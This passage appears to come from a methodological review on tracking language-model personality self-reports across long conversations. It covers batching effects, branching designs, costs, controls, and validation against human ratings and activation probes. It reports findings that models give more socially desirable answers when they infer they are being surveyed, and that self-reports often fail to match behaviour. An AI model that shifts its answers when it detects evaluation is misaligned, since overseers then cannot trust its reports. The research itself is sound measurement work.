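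Tosato and colleagues varied the wording of the items and compared runs with and without conversation history, which in this study means earlier items from the same questionnaire and the model's answers to them. History made the answers of the 19 smaller models more variable and those of the four larger models less variable. The larger models may have been keeping their answers consistent with earlier ones, which would lower the standard deviation without making any answer more accurate. Because the history didn't include ordinary dialogue, the results can't show how a long conversation with a user affects stability.

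Separate branches don't remove the effect of wording. Tosato and colleagues tested 100 paraphrases of each question, written by another model and checked by two of the researchers. In the four larger models, paraphrasing and reordering the questions together produced more variation than reordering alone. In the smaller models, adding paraphrases made no significant difference.

Answers also varied about as much after the items were reworded for models, for example from "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The reworded items can still be useful, since the answer to an item that fits its subject may depend on what came before it.

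### More desirable answers as items accumulate

Answers can also shift in one direction as the number of items grows. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of one to 20 items per prompt. Each batch had a fresh context. These are GPT-4's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

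| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

All five scores moved towards the end that people approve of, by an average of 0.82 points. Ten items per prompt were enough to produce most of this shift, an average of 0.71 points. With ten items, the other models shifted by 0.12 points (Llama 2) to 0.67 points (Llama 3).

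Salecha and colleagues think the models infer from several items that someone is testing their personality. After reading five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single item came from such a survey moved its score about as far as giving it five items at once. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, so the models weren't simply recalling familiar sentences. Reverse-keying every item cut the shift in scores to 0.37 points, while forward-keying every item left it at 0.76, so a habit of agreeing can't explain all of the shift.

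An item asked alone in a separate branch may still get the same desirable answer as an item in a batch if the prompt announces a survey. The standard prompt in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), for example, contains only one item but opens by telling the model that it is completing a psychometric questionnaire. A plain request to rate a statement avoids this.

In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) repeated the comparison in April 2025 with four later models. He told each one to imagine it was a random member of the public and gave it four health questionnaires 100 times, with the items either in separate calls or all together. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, answers were healthier when the items came together. On the GAD-7 anxiety scale, GPT-4o's average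 fell from 13.01 with separate calls to 7.57 with all the items together, and that of o1, a reasoning model, fell from 13.25 to 10.06. In one exception, GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw the whole alcohol questionnaire.

Giving the items separately didn't necessarily produce more accurate answers. O'Malley cites a German population survey with an average GAD-7 score of about 3, so the "random member of the public" was implausibly anxious when the items were given one at a time. He suggests that a model with little context may choose answers near the middle of the scale. He also notes that the full questionnaire was a longer prompt, so the shift might come from its length or clinical tone instead of an inference about being tested.

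The models he tested are now old too, and neither study tested today's leading models. Okada and colleagues did find socially desirable answers in newer models, but they did so by instructing the models to make a good impression, not by adding items. It is also unclear whether items sent in separate messages have the same effect as items in one prompt. In the therapy experiment by Khadangi and colleagues, ChatGPT reported far more symptoms when it was given one item per message than when it was given the whole test at once.

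Long questionnaires are more exposed to this shift. If 100 items share a prompt, the model answers each one with the other 99 in view, and none of these studies tested batches that large. The shift also pushes scores towards the end of the scale, which would make a real rise during a conversation harder to detect. GPT-4's agreeableness score had room to rise by 1.36 points when the items came one at a time, but by only 0.59 when they came in batches of 20.

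A shift in scores that is the same at every checkpoint doesn't affect the trajectory's shape, but a shift that depends on the number of items can distort it when that number changes. In the mixed design, some checkpoints use 100 items and others use only 30 of them. If each set went in a single prompt, the 30 shared items would appear with 70 others at some checkpoints and without them at the rest. Their scores could then drop at the 30-item checkpoints even if the model hadn't changed. Asking each item in its own branch avoids this problem.

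### Ratings at each turn and judgements afterwards

A small experiment with Llama-3.1-70B suggests that a single judgement of the whole conversation, made at the end, can't replace ratings made along the way. In each of three base conversations, a user asked for a summary of meeting notes and then scolded the model for eight turns. Each conversation had six alternative four-turn endings, ranging from apology and praise to more scolding. After every turn, the model rated how it was doing from 1 to 7. It also read pairs of complete transcripts and chose the one that was "better to go through".

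One pair of transcripts contained the same turns in a different order. The transcript that ended in scolding had the higher total of turn-by-turn ratings, 52.8 against 48.4, but the model chose the one that ended in apology and praise with a probability of 1.00. The final rating did not reliably predict the model's choice either. In another pair, the model chose a transcript with a final rating of 1.29 over one with 1.85, with a probability of 0.82.

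The experiment covered one task and three styles of scolding, and its main results come from a single model released in 2024. Swapping the labels A and B changed the chosen transcript in 29 of the 84 comparisons, and the analysis left these out. In most comparisons, the two transcripts shared their first nine turns, so the strong effect of the endings doesn't show that endings matter more than beginnings.

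Researchers could use even a reliable judgement made at the end only to compare whole conversations, not to find the turn at which a model changed. If they still want that judgement, they can ask for it in a final branch and report it separately from the trajectory.

### Four controls

Each control below repeats part of the measurement with one thing changed. The first three can use the same branches as the main study.

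| Control | What the researcher does | Artefact it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Gives the items with no conversation before them, on each day of the study | Changes in the service or the model version |
| Neutral text of equal length | Replaces the conversation with a bland one of the same length | Effects of length alone |
| Shuffled items | Gives the items in several orders after the same transcript | Effects of earlier items and answers |
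| Uninterrupted conversation | Runs the conversation without any questionnaire | Effects of the questions on later replies |

A model's scores can change between dates even without a conversation. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (*Personality testing of Large Language Models*, 2024) gave seven models the same questionnaires on two occasions. Agreement between the occasions was higher for Llama 3 and GPT-4o than for GPT-4 and Gemini. If a model's score in a fresh context moves by 0.3 points between Monday and Friday, a similar difference between conversations held on those days may have nothing to do with what the users wrote.

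The neutral text should itself be a conversation, because items about "my last three replies" can't be answered without earlier replies. Questions about spreadsheet formulas would do for many purposes. Such a control can reveal a decline that a fading persona doesn't fully explain. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that in task-based conversations, the quality of answers to general instructions fell in the later rounds even for models without a persona.

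If a caution score rises by 0.5 points between turns 10 and 40 of the real conversation and by 0.3 points over the same length of neutral text, the content of the conversation accounts for an estimated 0.2 points. Because this estimate combines four scores instead of two, its smallest detectable change is √2 times larger. A design that can detect a change of 0.16 points within one conversation can therefore detect only differences of about 0.23 or more between the two, so the 0.2 could still be error. No text is neutral for every construct, so using several different neutral texts is safer than using one.

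Researchers can shuffle the items to see how much the total score depends on their order when all the items are asked in one branch. If each item has its own branch, shuffling should change the total no more than repeating the run would. A larger change probably means that information is passing between branches, for example through a memory feature that the researcher forgot to turn off.

To check whether a live questionnaire disturbs the conversation, a researcher can give it at every checkpoint in half the conversations and only at the end in the other half. Scripted user messages keep the two halves comparable. If the final scores differ, or if observers rate the last ordinary replies differently, the earlier questionnaires have altered the conversation. Each half needs many conversations because random sampling makes the replies differ anyway. This comparison matters less when the questionnaire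 is given in separate branches, because the main conversation is then uninterrupted.

### A worked design and its cost

Giving 100 items once at each of ten checkpoints in 20 conversations would produce 20,000 answers. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* collected 11,796 completed self-reports from almost 4,000 conversations with three checkpoints each. The 20-conversation design covers far fewer conversations but follows each one more closely.

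If each of 100 items gets its own branch, the model must read 100 × 50,000 = 5 million input tokens at a checkpoint where the conversation is 50,000 tokens long. Earlier checkpoints require fewer tokens. If each conversation grows evenly from 5,000 tokens at the first checkpoint to 50,000 at the tenth, its ten transcripts add up to 275,000 tokens. Reading them for 100 items in 20 conversations takes 275,000 × 100 × 20 = 550 million tokens.

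The table compares the procedures without any reuse of shared text, at 40 tokens for each item with its answer.

| Procedure | Calls | Input tokens | Questionnaire text in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, one item per message | 20,000 | 950 million | Earlier items and answers from all checkpoints so far |
| One branch, one item per message | 20,000 | 590 million | Earlier items and answers from this checkpoint |
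| One branch, all items in one message | 200 | 6 million | All 100 items |
| A branch for each item | 20,000 | 550 million | That item only |

The discount for recently processed text comes from caching, in which the service stores the result of processing the text and reuses it. The 100 branches at a checkpoint all begin with the same transcript, so the service processes it in full only once. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, separate branches cost about as much as 61 million ordinary tokens instead of 550 million. To get the discount, the researcher has to put the transcript first in every prompt and the item last. The researcher should also send one item and wait for the answer before sending the other 99, so that the stored text is ready.

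If the items were given in batches of ten, the model would read only 55 million tokens, even without caching. But GPT-4 showed most of its shift towards desirable answers when a prompt contained ten items, so batches of that size may do little to prevent the shift.

Reasoning adds a separate cost. If a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, 20,000 answers produce 10 million output tokens of reasoning, which usually cost more per token than input. Tosato and colleagues found that answers generally varied more with reasoning than without it, so the reasoning setting has to stay the same throughout.

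The controls take little compute by comparison. Five neutral conversations, with ten checkpoints each, add a total of 5,000 answers. Each fresh-context test adds 100 answers, with almost no text to process.

If separate branches are still too expensive, the researcher can compare them with a single message of 100 items in two or three pilot conversations. The single message is acceptable if the two methods agree on the changes between checkpoints, even though the levels may differ. Each conversation should then keep the same item order throughout, and every conversation should have a different order. Constant order effects cancel when checkpoints within a conversation are compared, and the rest partly average out over the 20 conversations. None of the studies above tested this arrangement.

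### Settings to record

A later reader can't tell a change in the model from a change in the procedure without a record of both. Shao and colleagues saved each raw answer together with the model, language, questionnaire, item number and run number. A study with checkpoints needs more than that:

- the exact model version, and the date and time of every call
- whether the calls went through a programming interface or a chat app, with any hidden instructions, tools or memory features
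- temperature, other sampling settings, reasoning level and the limit on output length
- the full transcript up to each checkpoint, with its turn number and length in tokens
- the procedure (live, one branch or separate branches) and the exact text around each item
- the version, keying and position of each item, and the order of its answer options
- the raw reply, the score taken from it and, if available, the probabilities of the options
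- every refusal, failed call and repeated attempt
- whether caching was on, and what the service stored

Default settings need recording too. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used each provider's defaults to match ordinary use, and they note that differences between the models therefore reflect both the models and those settings. Connection failures or badly formatted answers left 2.14% of their long-conversation runs incomplete. If such failures become more common as the transcript grows, the conversations that remain at the last checkpoint may not be typical.

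Repeated runs are still necessary at temperature 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that answers can still vary because of rounding in the computation or unannounced model updates. It also recommends turning off caching for reliability tests, or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. If a service returns stored answers, 30 runs could be 30 copies of one run. Reusing a stored transcript doesn't cause this problem, because the model still generates each answer anew. An identifier at the start of the prompt would prevent that reuse and raise the cost, so it should go after the transcript.

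## Checking the scores against behaviour

Suppose a model rates its own caution at 4.2 at every checkpoint, and repeated runs differ by no more than 0.05 points. The score is repeatable, but the model may have learned in training to describe itself as careful regardless of how it replies. The score would then stay at 4.2 even if warnings disappeared from the replies. Reliability and the smallest detectable change can't reveal this, because both compare self-reports only with other self-reports.

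Testing whether a score reflects behaviour takes a measure from outside the questionnaire. There are four main kinds.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | People read the replies and rate them | Readers disagree, so each reply needs several |
| Model judges | Another model rates the replies | The judge may share the subject model's biases |
| Text counts | A program counts words, warnings or refusals | The count may miss the behaviour it stands for |
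| Activation measures | A probe estimates a state from the model's activations | The probe needs access to the model's internals and may track something else |

### Self-reports and behaviour in 25 models

Contreras used the first three measures to test his model-specific instrument. He wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each of his five scales. Each request gave a model the chance to show a behaviour without asking for it. The 25 models answered every request five times, producing 2,500 replies. He recruited 151 people online, who gave 906 ratings to a sample of 300 replies, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged the full set, except that none judged replies from its own developer's models.

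The table shows how closely the three sources agreed on which models showed more of each behaviour. The last column gives the reliability of the human ratings.

| Scale | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
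| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

Human readers and model judges agreed moderately well with each other, but the models' self-reports were almost unrelated to the readers' ratings. Guardedness is the clearest example because readers rated it most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while readers rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while readers rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average.

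Noisy ratings lower a correlation even when the underlying qualities are closely related. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

The self-report scores were averages of 30 runs per item, so their reliability was close to 1. Correcting the guardedness correlation for noise in the human ratings gives −0.14 ÷ √0.62 = −0.18. Contreras found corrected correlations between −0.18 and 0.26 for every scale except verbosity, so noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the lack of agreement.

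The corrected value for verbosity was 0.71. This is a partial exception at best, since the 95% interval for the uncorrected value of 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The corrected value also depends on the reliability estimate, and would be 0.89 with a reliability of 0.20 instead of 0.31, or 0.57 with a reliability of 0.50.

Self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies, 0.26 with the number of disclaimers, and 0.35 with the number of unrequested offers of further help. Only the last correlation had an interval that excluded zero, and it did so narrowly. The verbosity scale may therefore reflect a habit of adding extras more than the length of replies.

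Each count needs to be checked against readers' judgements. Contreras also counted phrases that usually mark a refusal, and found that models that used more of them seemed *less* guarded to readers, with a correlation of −0.42. He excluded that count from his conclusions.

With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 before it differs clearly from zero. Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Several of the 25 models share a developer, which makes the effective number even smaller, so the results for single scales are uncertain in both directions. The average over the five scales is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. This rules out even moderate agreement overall, at least for these 20 requests.

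### Problems with model judges

Relying only on model judges is risky, though researchers who track long conversations will be tempted to do so because the judges cost little and can rate every reply. On the responsiveness scale, which covers how far a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who had used only model judges would have concluded that the scale was valid.

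After Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, self-reports correlated at 0.67 with judges and 0.30 with humans, so the judges weren't simply rewarding long or heavily formatted replies. The correlation with judges may be higher because judges and subjects have learned a similar idea of a good assistant, which the judges apply to replies and the subjects apply to themselves. Adding more judges wouldn't solve this, because a shared bias makes them agree more.

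This result is provisional. The gap between 0.53 and 0.18 had a p-value of 0.04 in a single test, with no correction for the other scales. If all three measures reflected the same quality, the correlation between self-reports and humans should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the difference could be due to chance.

Judges also weigh length more heavily than people do when rating verbosity. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. If replies get shorter over 40 turns, a judge's verbosity ratings may fall steeply even though readers barely notice a change. Researchers should compare judges with people on extracts from both early and late checkpoints, because a judge that agrees with people about short conversations may not do so about long ones.

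Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. In Contreras's data, agreement between individual raters on a single reply was only 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the scale. Averaging several people's ratings improves reliability. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if one rating has a reliability of 0.30, the average of eight has a reliability of 0.77.

### Differences between models and changes within one

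Contreras compared models with each other, which doesn't show whether one model's self-report changes when its behaviour does. In these invented figures, changes in self-report follow changes in behaviour perfectly.

| Model | Self-report, turn 10 | Self-report, turn 40 | Rated behaviour, turn 10 | Rated behaviour, turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
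| C | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

At turn 10, the correlation between self-report and behaviour across the three models is zero, but each model's self-report changes by exactly as much as its behaviour. This would happen if each model overstated or understated its caution by its own fixed amount. A questionnaire meant to track change therefore needs evidence that changes in its scores match changes in behaviour.

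In *Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), models played 100 personas. Each persona filled in a 44-item Big Five inventory, read about a life event such as a promotion or a divorce, wrote a reflection on it, and filled in the inventory again. The researchers ran several checks on eight models.

| Check | Result across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Repeat the inventory with no event | Average change of 0.03 to 0.08 points |
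| Repeat it after an event and a reflection | Average change of 0.10 to 0.24 points |
| Reword the event | Same direction of change in 80% to 93% of event-trait combinations |
| Repeat the inventory after three unrelated turns | Correlation of 0.33 to 0.71 with the immediate changes |
| Compare score changes with changes in ten scenario decisions | Correlation of 0.003 to 0.105 |

The first four rows show that scores stayed nearly still when nothing happened, moved when something did, and kept part of the change after the conversation moved on. Those properties seem well suited to tracking, but the changes in scores had almost nothing to do with changes in what the personas chose to do. The correlation between the two was clearly above zero in only three of the eight models, and even the highest, 0.105 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, corresponds to about 1% of shared variance. When both measures changed,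 they changed in the same direction 48% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The decisions may be part of the problem. A score based on ten scenarios is coarse and often doesn't change. In GPT-5.5, both measures changed in only 383 of 5,500 possible combinations of persona, event and trait. If changes in the inventory scores had a reliability of 0.50 and changes in the decision scores had a reliability of 0.10, a true correlation of 0.47 would appear as 0.105. The decisions were also responses to hypothetical situations, so they are closer to questionnaire answers than to ordinary replies. Still, Wang and colleagues give good reason not to treat a stable, repeatable change in inventory scores as a change in behaviour.

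### Questionnaire profiles and likely replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a measure closer to everyday conversation, based on 104 real questions and dilemmas, each with five prepared replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires about their values and personality. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it.

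Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each of eight open-weight models would write each reply. A model's score for a trait was the average log-probability of the replies linked to that trait, with every question given equal weight. They then ranked each model's traits by score and compared this ranking with the one from the model's questionnaire answers.

| Rankings compared | Ten values | Big Five traits |
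|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Two questionnaires agree with each other much more closely than either agrees with the replies a model favours. Individual correlations vary widely, partly because only five traits are ranked. For the long Big Five questionnaire, they ranged from −0.50 to 0.90.

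The low agreement could mean that models have no stable traits of this kind, or that the probability score is too noisy to reveal them. Either would also explain why replies linked to the same trait didn't get similar probabilities, and why grouping them by trait explained no more of the variance than grouping them at random. Human ratings of the same replies did show some grouping by value, so the replies aren't meaningless. The score also covers fixed replies that the models didn't write, so it can't show how traits appear in free text.

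Song and colleagues found that questionnaire answers look so consistent partly because models recognise the trait an item measures. They rewrote all 84 items of the two long questionnaires to make the trait harder to recognise. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of score variance that the traits explained fell from 49% to 24% in the Big Five questionnaire and, less certainly, from 53% to 43% in the values questionnaire. Average agreement with the reply probabilities rose in both. Describing concrete behaviour seems to reduce answers based on recognising the trait, but most of the gap remains.

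They also told the models to play people of different ages, genders, political views and levels of education. The shifts in the models' answers to the long values questionnaire resembled the differences in values between real groups, with an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For the reply probabilities, the similarity was −0.03. A persona can evidently change a questionnaire score without a matching change in the replies. However, Serapio-García and colleagues found that personality descriptions affected the posts models wrote, so explicit descriptions may affect what models write more than demographic labels do.

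### Activation readings over several turns

Activation measures could detect a change before it is visible in the text. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built such a measure for Llama 3.1 8B and showed the readings to users. For each of six traits, including empathy and sycophancy, they prompted the model to show the trait and then its opposite. The difference between the average activations gave a direction v. The reading is

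s = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

where a is the activation at the last token of the user's message, just before the model replies. This is a projection like the one Lu and colleagues used, measured in units of v's own length.

In the experiment, 246 people chatted with the model for ten minutes and then rated its traits. Some saw readings that updated after every message, some saw one fixed reading from the start, and some saw none. In an earlier session without any readings, people's ratings after the chat were further from the activation scores than the predictions they had made beforehand. Seeing any readings narrowed the gap by 0.36 standard deviations compared with seeing none, and updated readings narrowed it more than fixed ones.

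This study shows that people can use the readings, but it doesn't show that the readings are right, because Karny and colleagues measured success by agreement with the same activation scores that the display was based on. One participant ignored the display, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top score for empathy, but the reading was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. The researchers count this as a large error by the participant, although they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive on the surface. The probe could equally be wrong, and only independent ratings of the replies could help to decide.

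Karny and colleagues did validate the readings in another way, using system prompts that told the model to show each trait at ten strengths. The readings closely followed the requested strength, with R² of at least 0.90. As with personas, explicit instructions are an easy test. In simulated conversations with the assistant persona, messages designed to bring out empathy raised its reading by 0.66 on average, but messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised that reading by only 0.06. The model may have resisted those messages, or the probe may be poor at detecting sycophancy.

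The most relevant research compares self-reports with probes turn by turn, and its conclusions have changed. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) initially reported that, across 40 ten-turn conversations, Llama 3.2 3B's ratings of its own happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity correlated at 0.40 to 0.76 with probe scores from the preceding reply. The expanded study, *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi), concluded instead that the ratings mainly reflected the model's state after the rating question.

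The studies differ in several ways, so no single cause explains the reversal. Shared trends are a general risk in such data. If a rating and a probe score both rise steadily over ten turns, they will correlate strongly even if neither responds to what happens at any particular turn. Removing the average trend from both series before correlating them is a simple precaution.

Martorell and Bianchi also tested whether the ratings were specific to the model and to the state being rated. At the same points in the conversation, they asked the model to rate "the assistant" and the user. Self-ratings correlated at 0.31 to 0.44 with ratings of the assistant and at 0.27 to 0.38 with ratings of the user. A higher self-rating for happiness may therefore reflect a more cheerful conversation rather than a change in the model. Self-ratings for a state were also often more closely related to the probe for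 a different state than to the matching probe.

However, when the researchers shifted the model's activations along a probe's direction, its ratings changed as expected. So a state inside the model can influence its self-report, even if an ordinary rating is a poor measure of that state.

A mismatch between a probe and a self-report doesn't show which one is wrong. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. At an early stage of training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. A probe can recover information that the model can't report and may not use. The disturbances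 in this experiment were artificial, but the same care is needed with probes for caution or warmth.

### Three positions on self-report

Some of this evidence supports dropping self-reports and rating behaviour directly. The replies are what users receive, and rating them from the transcript doesn't disturb the conversation. Researchers can also add new raters or new questions years later. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) applies a stricter test to self-reports by checking whether a model's answers about itself predict its own behaviour better than they predict that of a nearly identical model. Asking the model itself adds nothing if an outsider can answer as well. The models tested failed on questions about language.

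The main difficulty with this position is that a behaviour can only be observed when something prompts it. For example, a model can't show how it handles a risky request if nobody makes one. A researcher can often prompt the behaviour by making the same request in a branch of the conversation at every checkpoint, and this measures the behaviour more directly than a questionnaire item about it does.

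A second option is to keep the questionnaire but claim less for it. Contreras offers his instrument as a way to study how training shapes a model's self-description, without claiming that it predicts behaviour. Self-description can matter whatever the model's other replies are like, for example if a companion chatbot gradually starts to describe itself as devoted to one user. On this view the score should have a name such as "self-described caution". Even this smaller claim needs evidence, because a model may describe itself differently in a questionnaire than in conversation. The researcher should therefore compare the scores with the model's answers to an open question about itself.

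The third position is to use self-reports only where outside measures confirm them. The best argument for it is that self-reports may be more reliable for some behaviours and models than for others. In Contreras's data, self-reports of verbosity held up better than those of guardedness, and in *Don't Ask*, steering the activations did change the ratings. Anthropic reports some evidence that its Claude models can detect their own internal states, but calls the ability "highly unreliable and limited in scope". The most capable models it tested did best. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, also judge case by case. They accept a model's correct inference of its own temperature setting as introspection, but not a model's account of how it produced a piece of creative writing.

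Checking scales one at a time against behaviour can mislead researchers if they test many scales and keep only those that pass. If none of 12 scales tracks behaviour, the chance that at least one passes a test with a 5% error rate is 46%. A scale that passes needs a second test on new conversations.

For tracking behaviour, the first position has the most support, because nobody has yet shown that changes in a questionnaire score follow changes in a model's replies during a long conversation. The third could still prove right for some scales, but finding out requires a study designed to test it.

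### A validation study for a trajectory instrument

The design below is untested. It compares one model's scores on a caution scale at turns 10 and 40 of 180 conversations.

1. **Fix the instrument first.** Choose the items, the scoring and the smallest change worth detecting (here 0.20 points) before the study begins. Don't reuse conversations from the pilot.

2. **Induce changes without naming the trait.** Write 60 conversations to raise caution and 60 to lower it. In the first group, a user might report that earlier advice from a friend had gone badly wrong. In the second, the user might be an expert who handles every risk competently. Vary the topics within each group so that no single topic decides the result.

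3. **Include conversations with no expected change.** Write another 60 of the same length on neutral subjects. They show how often the score moves for no good reason.

4. **Give the behaviour an equal chance to appear.** At both checkpoints, make the same three requests in separate branches, each leaving room for a warning. Collect the last three ordinary replies as well, since the answers to test requests may not be typical.

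5. **Rate the replies blind.** Remove turn numbers, shuffle the extracts from all conversations and checkpoints, and give each to eight people. With two checkpoints, that makes 2,880 sets of ratings for the test requests. Raters shouldn't know the group or the self-report. The test requests help here because raters can see the request and the answer without the conversation. Asking raters to guess whether an extract came early or late shows whether the blinding worked.

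6. **Add two comparison questionnaires.** Ask the model the same items about the user, where they make sense. Also give the transcript to a different model and have it answer the items about the subject model.

7. **State in advance what would count as failure.** The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Question | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Do scores respond to a real change? | Raters see a clear difference between the raised and lowered groups, but the average changes in self-report differ by less than 0.20 points |
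| Do scores stay still otherwise? | The score change exceeds the smallest detectable change in seven or more of the 60 neutral conversations |
| Do score changes follow behaviour? | The correlation between changes in self-report and changes in blind ratings is 0.16 or lower |
| Do they follow the right behaviour? | Changes in self-reported caution follow rated warmth at least as closely as rated caution |
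| Does the model's own answer add anything? | The other model's answers follow the blind ratings at least as well |

If raters see no difference between the raised and lowered groups, the scripts have failed and the study can't test the instrument's sensitivity. The limit of seven comes from the 5% false-alarm rate. About three of 60 unchanged conversations should exceed the threshold, and seven or more would do so only 3% of the time. If raters see a real change in a neutral conversation, it shouldn't count as a false alarm.

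The researcher should calculate the correlation within the three groups, subtracting each group's average change first. Otherwise, a script that affects the self-report and the behaviour separately could create a correlation between them. The limit of 0.16 assumes the researcher regards a correlation below 0.30 as useless. With 180 conversations, an observed value of 0.16 or less makes a true value of 0.30 unlikely, a value of 0.43 or more makes it likely that the true value exceeds 0.30, and anything in between is inconclusive.

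Noise could easily lower a good instrument's correlation into that middle range. If the true correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities of the two change scores are 0.80 and 0.50, the expected observed correlation is 0.60 × √0.40, or 0.38. Raising the second reliability to 0.80 brings it to 0.48. The pilot should therefore estimate the reliability of changes in the human ratings, which is usually lower than the reliability of a rating at one checkpoint. If the reliability of those changes is too low, the researcher should add raters or test requests.

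A successful result would apply only to this model, this scale and conversations like these. A new model version needs at least a smaller repeat of the study, because further training can change how a model describes itself without changing its replies in the same way.
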